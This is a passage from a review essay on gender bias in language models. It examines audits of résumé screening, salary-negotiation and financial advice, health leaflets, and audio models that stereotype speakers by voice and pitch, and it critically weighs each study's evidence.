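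The wording of the advertisements supports the theory more directly. Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. It also chose women more often when advertisements used words about communication and helping, and men more often when they used words about money, power and technology. These two groups of words closely resemble communion and agency. However, advertisements for jobs mostly held by women may mention empathy more often, so the model could be recognising the occupation rather than responding to the trait.

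When Kitahara and Yamaguchi showed the models only the job titles, such as "Regional Director" or "Patient Care Coordinator", the difference between agentic and communal jobs was no longer significant for either sex. This makes it less likely that the models were matching candidates to the people who usually do each job, because the titles alone should then have been enough to produce the difference. All six models were small, however, and the test should be repeated with larger ones before anyone relies on the result.

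Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the widest range of occupations, 177, and found no clear gradient across them in post-trained models. The theory's predictions about evaluation therefore have some support from smaller open models but little from this audit, which is the best suited to test them.

### Would a model penalise an assertive woman?

None of the audits described here tests for the prescriptive form of prejudice, such as penalising women but not men for being assertive. The researchers gave applicants names, qualifications and work histories but did not vary their assertiveness. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the assertiveness of the advertisement but included nothing about the candidate's behaviour.

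The experiment on blame by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to testing for a prescriptive stereotype, because models judged the same conduct by women and by men. The models were more lenient towards women. But the accounts covered every kind of personal conflict, so a model could be lenient towards women on average and still judge them harshly for giving orders. Researchers could check this by sorting the accounts by how assertive the person was. If the leniency shrank or reversed for the most assertive women, that would be evidence of a prescriptive stereotype.

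The résumé audits do not show that models lack this bias. Résumés leave out the kind of material an employer would give a model to summarise staff feedback or draft performance reviews.

### Has training against bias gone too far?

Many researchers suspect that developers trained models to favour women while trying to stop them from disadvantaging women. Gaebler and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but say the cause is unclear. Gao and colleagues also favour this explanation. They point out that OpenAI's models went from favouring men in 2023 to showing no gender gap in 2026, and that models' race and gender gaps tend to be correlated. GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White applicants and also the only one that favoured men. A single change in training could have shifted both gaps.

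The strongest evidence comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler, who compared the same models before and after post-training and found that women's advantage increased. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) provide some indirect support in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They audited embedding models, which turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors and look for close matches. Developers do not train these models to converse, so they have less reason to teach them tactful answers. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the models favoured female names only 11 per cent of the time.

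The preference can also depend on how the job advertisement is worded. In their tests on race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared advertisements that stressed equal opportunity with ones that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models rated Black candidates 1.29 points above White ones on a ten-point scale under the equal-opportunity wording, but the difference was only 0.09 under the other. If the same happens with gender, a model's apparent preference for women may partly be a response to language about fairness, and an audit that includes such language will find a stronger preference.

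But the evidence that models once favoured men and now favour women is weak. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, and when An and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, it favoured women. The two teams may have used different versions, and they asked different questions, since one asked for a score and the other for a yes or no. Whatever the reason, conflicting results from one model cannot show how a whole generation of models behaved.

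Another possible source is the women-are-wonderful effect, which models could have learned from people's writing. The results on pay also fit poorly with the idea of a general correction in women's favour. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, reports that most of them were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé but offered the women slightly less money. The gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries combined. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so neither answer could have influenced the other. Developers may have trained the models on questions that resemble well-known forms of discrimination, such as whom to hire, but not on less obvious ones.

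Models can be trained against bias without coming to favor one gender. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, researchers trained some image-and-text models to give "yes" and "no" equal probability when asked about a person's traits, skills or job. This reduced the differences between women and men but somewhat lowered the models' general performance. Telling a model to be fair works less well. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion did not reliably narrow the gaps.

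Gulati and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human feedback reduces explicit bias much more effectively than implicit bias. GPT-4o mini's results fit this pattern. It chose women slightly more often than men when picking between candidates, but gave women almost a year less experience than men when writing résumés.

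## Do language models advise women and men differently?

Born and colleagues audited four language models' advice on job negotiations. All four advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, even though none of them significantly favoured men in the résumé audits described earlier.

In a survey of 2,131 adults reported by HR Dive, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate.

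### How much to ask for

Born and colleagues began with an exploratory study of 6,000 queries. They modelled the prompts on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each prompt stated the user's gender, age (35 or 45) and job (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant), and allowed an open-ended answer. The recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job.

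In the second study, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time only first names and pronouns revealed the candidate's gender. Every model again recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

The pooled gap was $5,820. Born and colleagues put little weight on this figure because it depends on each model's share of the queries. Each model supplied a quarter of them, so Claude alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and the other three average only about $2,450. The direction of the gap is well established for these models, but its size depends heavily on which one a person uses.

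The models also suggested a wider salary range for men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4 mini's spanned $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues take this to mean that the models encouraged men to be more flexible. The men's ranges may also be wider because their targets were higher, since 10 per cent either side of a larger number is a wider range.

Audits of older models found similar gaps. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary a user should request for junior and senior posts in five fields in Denver. They describe cases in which the models suggested substantially lower salaries for women. They also report significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons between users, but that total is a poor guide to gender bias because most of the 400 comparisons concerned ethnicity or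 migrant status and only 40 were between women and men.

In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues had models mark users' answers to multiple-choice questions. Wherever gender made a significant difference, the model accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, even when the answer was wrong. Models can evidently mark women more leniently and still recommend lower salaries for them.

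### What else to negotiate for

In the first study by Born and colleagues, standard job benefits such as health insurance and pensions came up about equally often in advice to women and men, but less standard ones did not. Advice to women contained 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61 per cent of the mentions of stock options and 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement.

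Born and colleagues used these answers to draw up a list of 25 employment terms. In the second study, the four models ranked these terms by priority for each candidate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models gave the term higher priority for women, and one below 1 means they gave it higher priority for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
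| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

If remote work had an even chance of reaching the top half of a man's list, an odds ratio of 2.32 would give it about a 70 per cent chance of reaching the top half of a woman's. If equity had an even chance for a man, an odds ratio of 0.61 would give it about a 38 per cent chance for a woman.

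Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. But the count of 14 probably overstates how many terms the models associated with men, because moving one term up a ranking pushes others down. If a model moved only remote work and parental leave up the list for women, every term they passed would rank lower for women and look like a male priority. In the first study, models did not have to rank anything, and stock options and severance packages still came up more often for men, so the ranking task is unlikely to have created the whole pattern.

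Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi similarly found that a model choosing candidates for Indian job advertisements tended to pick women for jobs that offered remote work or flexible schedules and men for jobs that involved travel or night shifts.

### Roles or traits?

For each term, Born and colleagues then calculated how much more important the models had made it for men than for women. They compared these differences with the 500 Americans' ratings mentioned earlier, which ran from −10 (strongly associated with breadwinners) to +10 (strongly associated with caregivers).

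The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.71. It is negative because the terms people associated with caregivers were mostly those the models ranked higher for women. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but the relationship appeared in all four models.

This is strong evidence that the models' advice follows role stereotypes. But role congruity theory also depends on people inferring traits from roles, such as thinking women are warm because they see women care for others.

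The study by Born and colleagues didn't have the 25 terms rated for agency or communion. A model could connect women with parental leave without connecting them with warmth, because articles about parental leave mostly mention mothers. Some of the results fit women's and men's roles better than the traits. Client engagement sounds communal because it involves getting on with people, yet it came up mostly in advice to men. So did better equipment, which has little to do with ambition or dominance. A researcher could test this cheaply by asking another 500 people to rate the same terms for agency and communion, then checking which set of ratings better predicts the models' rankings.

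### Messages written for women and men

Pauli and colleagues measured agency and communion in the style of messages, not in the content of advice. They took 150 requests for a persuasive message, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 requests for a political argument, and made two versions of each by adding "female" or "male" before the recipient. When Llama 3.3 wrote a message inviting a sibling to learn a language, it stressed careers and skills for a brother and spending time together for a sister.

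GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the two messages in each pair and scored the difference from −3 to +3 on each of 19 features of persuasive language. It scored each pair twice, with the order reversed, so that any preference for the first message would cancel out. Messages for women were generally more affectionate, polite, emotional and communal. Messages for men were more direct and agentic, and appealed more to logic. This pattern appeared across all 13 models. GPT-5's messages differed more between women and men than those of the older GPT-4.1, so newer models do not necessarily show smaller differences.

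If GPT-4o associates women with warmth, it may rate another model's message as warmer merely because the recipient is a woman. Pauli and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3's output by replacing words such as "woman" with neutral ones and having GPT-4o score the messages again. The pattern of scores barely changed, and the two sets correlated at .99. Human readers also tended to pick the messages for women as warmer. This is good evidence that the difference in warmth lies in the writing itself.

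When Pauli and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write in 15 other languages, the same stereotypes largely persisted. The size of the difference did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages. The model may have had one stereotype for everyone, but the instructions were always in English, which could also explain the result.

Pauli and colleagues defined agentic language as showing competence, assertiveness and independence. Their combined score cannot show whether the models associated men with competence or with assertiveness. This matters for role congruity theory because most Americans now see women and men as equally competent but still see men as more assertive.

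### Are models predicting what women want?

Different advice for women and men may reflect a sensible guess about what they want. If women on average care more about flexible hours and men care more about pay, an adviser who knows nothing else about a client might reasonably raise flexible hours first with a woman. Using different persuasive styles could be defended in the same way if women and men respond to different styles, but Pauli and colleagues did not test whether they do.

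Born and colleagues reply that applying even an accurate average to an individual is statistical discrimination. People rely on averages all the time, and an adviser needs a starting point, but a chatbot can also ask the user what she wants, which would be more useful to her than a guess based on her name.

They also reply that preferences depend on circumstances, such as who will be expected to look after the children. They cite research in which women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differed less once people saw how much pay those terms would cost them over the long run. If so, a model that recommends flexible hours without mentioning the lost pay may encourage a choice that some women would not make with fuller information.

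Average preferences are a much weaker defence of the salary gap, because few people want less money for the same job. A lower target might be prudent if employers dislike women who ask for a lot, as the prescriptive form of prejudice would predict. But the adviser should then explain the risk and let the woman decide, because quietly lowering the number would pass the employer's prejudice on to her.

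Changing who asks is one way to test whether a model's advice depends on what the user is likely to want. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) describes such a test on four older versions of ChatGPT. When applicants stated their pronouns and asked what salary to request, GPT-4 Turbo recommended $1,324 more on average for "he" than for "she", and GPT-4o recommended $809 more. When an employer asked what to offer the same candidate, GPT-4 Turbo recommended $132 more for men than for women, while GPT-4o recommended $551 less. Neither employer difference was significant under the study's strict threshold.

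The gap did not appear when the employer asked, as it should have if these two models placed a lower value on women's work. The result fits better with the models guessing what a woman would want or dare to ask for, which counts against role congruity as an explanation. The gaps were small, however, compared with the effect of changing the asker from employer to applicant, which raised both models' recommendations by more than $22,000. Few applicants state their pronouns before asking about pay, so the test would be worth repeating with the models that Born and colleagues used.

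### Separating the user's words from the model's assumptions

When they write their own prompts, women and men may ask for different things, and a good adviser should respond to that. To separate this from the effect of gender itself, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and seeking advice on spending and investing. They then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83 per cent of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender.

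A prompt written by a woman might therefore be labeled as a man's. Comparing prompts by the author's gender shows the effect of what people wrote, while comparing them by label shows the effect of stated gender with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table gives both effects, in percentage points, on the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Recommendation | Woman wrote the prompt | Label said "woman" |
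|---|---|---|
| Share of savings in diversified stock funds | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Share in individual stocks, crypto, gold and similar | −0.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Saving rate | −0.88 (not significant) | −1.76 (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the gap in stock funds came from what women and men wrote. For example, men mentioned stocks more often, and women were more likely to mention debt and safe deposits. The remaining third came from the label, and is harder to defend as a guess about preferences because the model already had each person's own account of their finances. But many people may not have said how much risk they would accept, so the model may still have had to guess.

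The effect of the label is small: 0.54 points, or $540 for someone with $100,000 in savings. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent identical prompts to the model five times, the share it recommended putting in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, so no woman could detect the bias from her own conversations. The same paper cites an audit of 33 models that found an average gender gap of 1.8 points in recommended stock holdings.

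Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who followed the model's advice every year. Those who received the advice given to women's prompts had $60,000 (4.1 per cent) less at age 60 than those who received the advice given to men's. The simulation used the original prompts without the added labels, so this gap combines the effects of women's own words with those of any assumptions the model made about them. The labelling experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

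The two-thirds that came from the prompts may not all reflect what women want, either. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that prompts written in a style more common among women, with more hedges and more use of "we", received shorter, less formal and less sophisticated answers. Models tend to copy a user's style, but this did not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.2 might likewise have responded partly to how women wrote, not only to what they asked about. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* compared answers to users with different names, and it acknowledges that information other than a name probably affects the answers too.

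Defending different advice on the grounds that women and men have different preferences on average also assumes that the models have those averages right. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) compared consultations that models had written in Indian languages with real ones in Telugu. In the generated consultations, female patients sought reassurance 14 percentage points more often than male patients, and doctors were less directive with women. In the real ones, the gender differences were small or reversed, with men seeking more reassurance and doctors being more directive with women. The real data covers only one language, but the comparison shows that models can generate plausible gender differences that don't match real consultations.

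Saving advice may vary between countries or models. Choukhmane and colleagues found no significant gender gap in it, but *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models often gave men in India larger savings targets than women. One man was told to save at least 10 per cent of his income, while one woman was told to save a little each month, even just 100 rupees. Another man was told to build an emergency fund to cover six months' expenses, and a woman was told to cover at least three months'. The researchers selected these examples, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

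### Audits that find little or no difference

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected real questions about education, jobs, money and health from forums such as Reddit and Quora, and wrote a female and a male version of each. They found no significant gender difference in any category. Answers to individual questions often differed, but some favoured the woman and others the man, so the differences cancelled out.

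This does not contradict Born and colleagues, because Prabhune and colleagues measured how much information an answer contained, and an answer about parental leave could contain as much as one about stock options. The differences on single questions are also hard to interpret, since a model can give noticeably different answers to the same prompt. *Chatbots and Diabetes* has a similar limitation. It reports that four chatbots gave women and men answers of about the same length, averaging 315 and 328 words, but length does not measure content.

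Health advice is harder to assess because some differences between women and men are medically justified. In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) asked GPT-4 to adapt seven leaflets on preventing heart disease for women and for men. The new versions contained much more relevant information, such as the effect of menopause on risk. But in one pair, GPT-4 kept housekeeping and gardening as examples of exercise only in the women's version, and in a leaflet for men it suggested affordable gyms. Three of the women's leaflets described women as more prone to stress without citing evidence. The study cannot show how common such stereotypes are in ordinary health advice, because it covered only 14 leaflets, all written in response to a request for differences.

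A fairer medical test changes the patient's gender only where it should not matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed cases that contained gender-specific medical details, then swapped or deleted the patient's gender in the rest. They also rewrote some cases in a more emotional or anxious tone. Five models and a group of physicians judged whether the patient could stay at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. The models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did, but for several models tone mattered more than gender. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when patients described their symptoms more colourfully. Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often the models departed from the physicians' judgement but did not establish whether women received more or less care. Their results therefore show that the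 models are unreliable, but not that they follow a stereotype.

In dentistry, gender has almost no effect. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports an audit of three models that assessed dental X-rays, with the patient's sex stated in the prompt. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better on a five-point scale and recommended very slightly less invasive treatment for them.

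Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the largest salary gap in the study by Born and colleagues. The contrast may arise because an X-ray gives the model something to base its answer on, while a question about salary leaves much more to guesswork. Born and colleagues included few details about the candidates in their first study, to give the models room to choose what to recommend. A woman who describes her experience, her current pay and what she wants from the job might therefore receive advice much closer to a man's. Researchers could test this by adding those details one at a time and measuring how quickly the gap shrinks.

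## What changes when a system hears or speaks with a voice?

People who type to a chatbot can usually avoid revealing their gender. Only 17 per cent of the prompts that Choukhmane and colleagues collected for their test of financial advice revealed the writer's gender. People who speak to a system have much less choice, because pitch, timbre and intonation carry information about gender in every utterance and cannot easily be disguised.

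Some voice systems convert speech to text before a language model processes it, so the model doesn't receive the sound of the speaker's voice. An audio language model processes that sound directly. It responds faster and avoids transcription errors, but it can also treat a woman and a man differently when they say the same words.

### The same words in two voices

Holtermann and colleagues tested eight audio language models with 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, averaging about 12 seconds. They paired each recording of a woman with one of similar length in which a man of similar age and accent said the same words. Most of the speakers were real people with British or American accents, and 400 recordings used synthetic voices.

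The models had to say which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were adjectives, such as "collaborative" and "independent". The other twelve each contained two occupations from the same field. Holtermann and colleagues chose the occupations with the largest and smallest shares of women in each category of US labour statistics. They worded the question in three ways, and each model gave 49,320 answers about occupations and as many about adjectives.

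Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias. Its log odds ratio for occupations was 0.63, so its odds of choosing the male-typed occupation were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women. If it had chosen male-typed and female-typed occupations equally often overall, it would have given the male-typed one to about 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women. Five of the eight models showed significant stereotyping on both kinds of term, though two of them had log odds ratios below 0.1. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias.

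Some of the occupation pairs, such as lawyer and legal assistant or head cook and server, differ in status, so a model that associated men with status would give the same answers. Other pairs, such as machinist and dry-cleaning worker, differ little in either status or the warmth they seem to require. A combined figure for all twelve pairs does not show which explanation is right. Knowing whether the bias was larger for childcare workers and barbers would be more useful, because childcare clearly calls for more communion.

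The adjectives, in pairs such as "dominant" and "submissive" or "cold" and "warm", are closer to agency and communion than the occupations are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds ratio for adjectives was 0.34, about half its figure for occupations, and the next two most biased models also stereotyped occupations more than adjectives. Perhaps the models mainly learned direct associations between gender and jobs, rather than inferring them from traits. But nobody matched the two lists for how strongly people associate their terms with women and men, so the difference is only weak evidence for this.

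### Who should lead?

In another test, Holtermann and colleagues played models two recordings of the same words, one by a woman and one by a man. Each model wrote a short profile of each speaker and then suggested which speaker should take each of two roles. In one scenario, the speakers were colleagues on a new project, with paired roles such as leader and supporter.

The models in this test could all tell women from men well, and all of them significantly favoured the man for the leading role. They also tended to assign the man to the physics class and the woman to the humanities class. When choosing between workshops on working life and home life, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about three stereotyped choices for every one that went against the stereotype.

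The profiles were stereotyped too. In profiles generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of "authoritative" appearing were almost ten times as high for men as for women, and the odds of "collaborative" appearing were about five times as high for women as for men.

Of these audio tests, this one comes closest to showing the descriptive form of prejudice. The models ascribed more agency to the man and then judged him better suited to lead, as Eagly and Karau would expect a person to do. In most text audits, by contrast, models slightly favoured female applicants and managers.

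The voice may not be the only reason for the contrast. A résumé gives a model qualifications to assess. In this task, the model had to invent a personality from a few seconds of unrelated speech and then choose between two people. Researchers could check this by giving the same models the same task in writing, with a woman's name and a man's name in place of the recordings.

### Is a voice a stronger cue than a name?

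For the choice between two terms, Holtermann and colleagues did compare spoken with written input. They gave four of the models a transcript of each recording, introduced by a common female or male first name. The table gives the log odds ratios.

| Model | Occupations, voice | Occupations, name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
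| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Three of the four models stereotyped people more when they heard a voice than when they were given a name. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of occupations, the odds ratio was about 1.9 with a voice and 1.3 with a name. GPT-4o Audio did the reverse, and on the logarithmic scale its bias on occupations was more than four times as large with a name as with a voice.

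GPT-4o Audio was also the only model that consistently declined to guess a speaker's gender from a recording. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid drawing conclusions about people from their voices but not from their names. If so, developers can reduce this kind of bias, but a safeguard for one cue may not work for another.

Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice systematically amplifies discrimination, but this is too strong because one of the four models is a clear exception. The difference between voice and text may also reflect the strength of the gender cue more than sound itself, because a voice lasts for the whole recording, while a name at the start of a transcript is easy to overlook. A transcript that began "I am a woman" would make a fairer comparison.

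### What if the model cannot tell?

A model cannot treat women and men differently by voice unless something in the sound distinguishes them. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for Voxtral and 36 per cent for Llama-Omni. Models that were good at this tended to have larger log odds ratios than those that were poor at it, whose ratios were near zero. Holtermann and colleagues point out that standard tests of audio models give higher scores for recognising gender, so developers who aim for high scores may unintentionally increase the potential for bias.

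The correlation is weak evidence about cause because it covers so few models, and those that recognised gender well were typically also larger and more capable. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, ran a better test by changing how well the same model could recognise gender. They attached a small classifier to the part of the model that processes sound, to predict the speaker's gender. They then adjusted that part so that the classifier failed, while training the model to keep its other abilities.

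Al Ali and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They trained a copy of each original model to recognise gender but to answer as the altered model would when gender was irrelevant. The table gives the log odds ratios for occupations and adjectives together, using the real recordings from the earlier study.

| Model | Original | Less able to recognise gender | Trained to disregard gender |
|---|---|---|---|
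| Qwen2-Audio | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Bias fell in all three models when they became worse at recognising gender, which is good evidence that recognition contributes to it. But lower accuracy did not always mean that a model had lost the ability to recognise gender. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell to near chance because it called 95.5 per cent of speakers female. Nemotron often declined to answer, but was still right 81 per cent of the time when it did. It also kept more of its bias than the other two. Two of the models used the wrong pronoun for speakers more often than before.

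The gentler method barely reduced bias in the two newer models. Over 80 per cent of the versions that Al Ali and colleagues saved during training were more biased than the originals. The table shows the least biased versions that met their other requirements, so the small improvements may be due to chance.

They blame the training data, a large public collection of questions and answers about recordings. One answer states that the speaker's female gender contributes to "a nurturing and gentle tone" and may make her message seem "less authoritative". This repeats the stereotype that women are communal but lack agency, and models learn it as a correct answer. Audio language models can therefore pick up stereotypes from their speech training as well as from text.

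### Does pitch drive the bias?

Holtermann and colleagues sorted their recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed occupation for 49.9 per cent of the lowest voices and 68.2 per cent of the highest. All eight models chose female-typed terms more often for the highest voices. For the three models that had shown no significant gender bias, the difference was only about 3 to 4 percentage points. A man with a high voice or a woman with a low one may therefore get different answers from those given to other people of the same gender.

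They then lowered the highest voices in steps, from a median of 219 Hz to 99 Hz, and repeated the test with adjectives. The models chose fewer female-typed adjectives as the pitch fell. At the closest point, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them for 47.1 per cent of the lowered voices and 46.6 per cent of the naturally low ones.

That near-perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Holtermann and colleagues chose the step that came closest to the low voices for each model. On average, that step was about four-fifths of the way down. The gradual change is better evidence that altering a voice alters the answers, but it does not show that pitch alone is responsible, since the software shifted every frequency in the recording.

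The software itself also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced female-typed adjectives for 25 per cent of the lowest voices in their original form and 34 per cent after a shift too small to hear. This 9-point increase was larger than the original 8-point gap between the lowest and highest voices. The researchers allowed for this by processing the comparison recordings with the same software, but it shows how easily an irrelevant feature of a recording can change a model's description of the speaker.

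As a possible remedy, Al Ali and colleagues shifted all the voices to the same pitch, 144 Hz. Qwen3-Omni still identified the speaker's gender 66 per cent of the time, and the three models' scores on a general test of audio understanding fell by 4 to 6 points.

### Would people still use it?

Holtermann and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults how they would react if a chatbot inferred attributes such as gender or age from their voice and adjusted its answers. About 44 per cent said they would avoid using voice. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 43 per cent said they would definitely avoid it, compared with 8 per cent of daily users. Women were more reluctant than men, as were people under 60 compared with older people.

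The researchers worry that voice could put off some of the people it would help most, such as those who find typing difficult. A third of respondents said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them. But someone who has never used a chatbot may not want to talk to one, whatever it infers, so the gap between non-users and daily users probably overstates the effect of the inference. The question also didn't mention stereotypes. A person might welcome a system that spoke more slowly to older users and still object to one that steered women away from physics.

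### How much depends on the question?

Multiple-choice tests have a weakness that can look like gender bias. In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) gave Qwen2-Audio 732 short recordings and asked it to pick a suitable continuation from three options. For a speaker who mentioned being the parent of twins, one option was about healthy meals, one was about teaching the twins to throw a ball, and an irrelevant one was about cats.

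The model tended to avoid whichever option came first, especially for female voices. If a test always listed the female-typed answer second, the model could appear to stereotype women when it was only responding to the order. The difference between female and male voices was small (0.06 to 0.10 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and the study covered only one model. Still, the result is a good reason to vary the order of the answers many times.

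Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues also tried 60 questions about pairs such as a dentist and a dental hygienist. The model gave the stereotyped answer with a probability of 0.77 for female voices and 0.60 for male ones. Instructing the model to go against stereotypes, with an example, lowered this probability to 0.43 for male voices but raised it to 0.83 for female voices. I would not read much into this, because the written question contained "she" or "he" to match the voice, so the model could have answered from the text alone.

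Lin and colleagues let the models write freely instead of choosing from answer options. They used recordings of 91 actors, each speaking the same 12 neutral sentences in six emotions. Besides the stories, hobbies and job assessments described earlier, they asked the models to profile a customer in a luxury shop and to write a casting director's memo about an actor. Scores again range from 0 (identical distributions) to 100 (no overlap).

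| Task | Average score | Highest score of any model | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 45.9 | 12 of 12 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 38.0 | 12 of 12 |
| Profiling a customer | 10.6 | 28.8 | 12 of 12 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 22.2 | 12 of 12 |
| Assessing a job candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 | 5 of 12 |

DeSTA, a model built on Llama 3.1, had the highest score for hobbies, 46. By Lin and colleagues' formula, this means that its answers for women and men overlapped by 54 per cent, although they describe the answers as barely overlapping. The difference is still large. DeSTA tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. As a shop assistant, it directed women to handbags and cosmetics and men to electronics.

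The casting memo is an evaluation, like the job assessment, yet it produced a significant difference in every model. In one example, DeSTA gave a man top billing and kept his character until the season finale, but wrote that a woman who spoke the same line had "limited star power" and would probably leave mid-season. Audio models can therefore stereotype people when evaluating them, not only when telling stories or giving advice. The casting task may also have suited the recordings better, because they were of actors performing, whereas a neutral sentence gives a recruiter almost nothing to assess.

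The speakers were actors, and women and men may have performed anger or sadness differently, so some of the gap could be a response to the acting. Repeating the analysis with only the emotionally neutral recordings would help to show whether it is.

### When the words contradict the voice

In the tests so far, women and men said the same things. In ordinary use, a speaker's words can also suggest a gender to the model. For *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person passages, without gendered words, about subjects that people associate with women, with men or with neither. A synthetic female voice and a synthetic male voice read each passage in English, Spanish or Mandarin, which gave 180 recordings.

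Five models had to state the speaker's gender in one word. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the subject matched the voice, was neutral, or clashed with the voice.

| Model | Match | Neutral | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
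| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

In English, GPT-4o Audio identified every man who talked about a female-typed subject as a woman, and every woman who talked about a male-typed subject as a man. Liu and colleagues estimate that each step, from a male-typed subject to a neutral one or from a neutral subject to a female-typed one, multiplied its odds of answering "female" by 22. One such step would raise a 10 per cent chance of answering "female" to about 71 per cent. The multiplier was 24 for Gemini and between 1.7 and 3.4 for the other three models.

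The paper's results show that the subject being discussed influenced every model's judgment of a speaker's gender to some degree. The paper goes further and states that every model decides gender from the content and not the voice. That describes GPT-4o Audio fairly well, but Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in English or Spanish when content and voice clashed.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models must have recognised the voices, because most made few mistakes when subject and voice matched. But a model that ignored the voice and went by the subject alone would do just as well on those recordings. The neutral passages are a better guide. Gemini was wrong on only 3 per cent of them, so it could clearly use the voice, yet a stereotyped subject was enough to override the voice. GPT-4o Audio was wrong on 29 per cent, which suggests it made less use of the voice. This would fit with a safeguard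 like the one that stopped it from guessing gender in the earlier study, although here it usually answered.

The error also appeared when the models weren't asked about gender. When they summarised each passage in the third person, most were more likely to write "she" if the topic was female-typed, regardless of who was speaking. A man who describes his day at a nursery could therefore be called "she" in meeting minutes.

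These models infer a gender from a role, whereas role congruity theory describes people who know someone's gender and judge how well that person fits a role. Both depend on the same association between gender and role. The result also makes it harder to predict how a model will treat a real speaker. If it misidentifies a male nursery worker as a woman, it might then give him the advice it gives to women.

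Liu and colleagues chose the passages with the help of language models and one human checker, and used only one female and one male voice in each language. Each combination had ten passages, so the percentages for single languages are rough.

### Which voice does a system choose?

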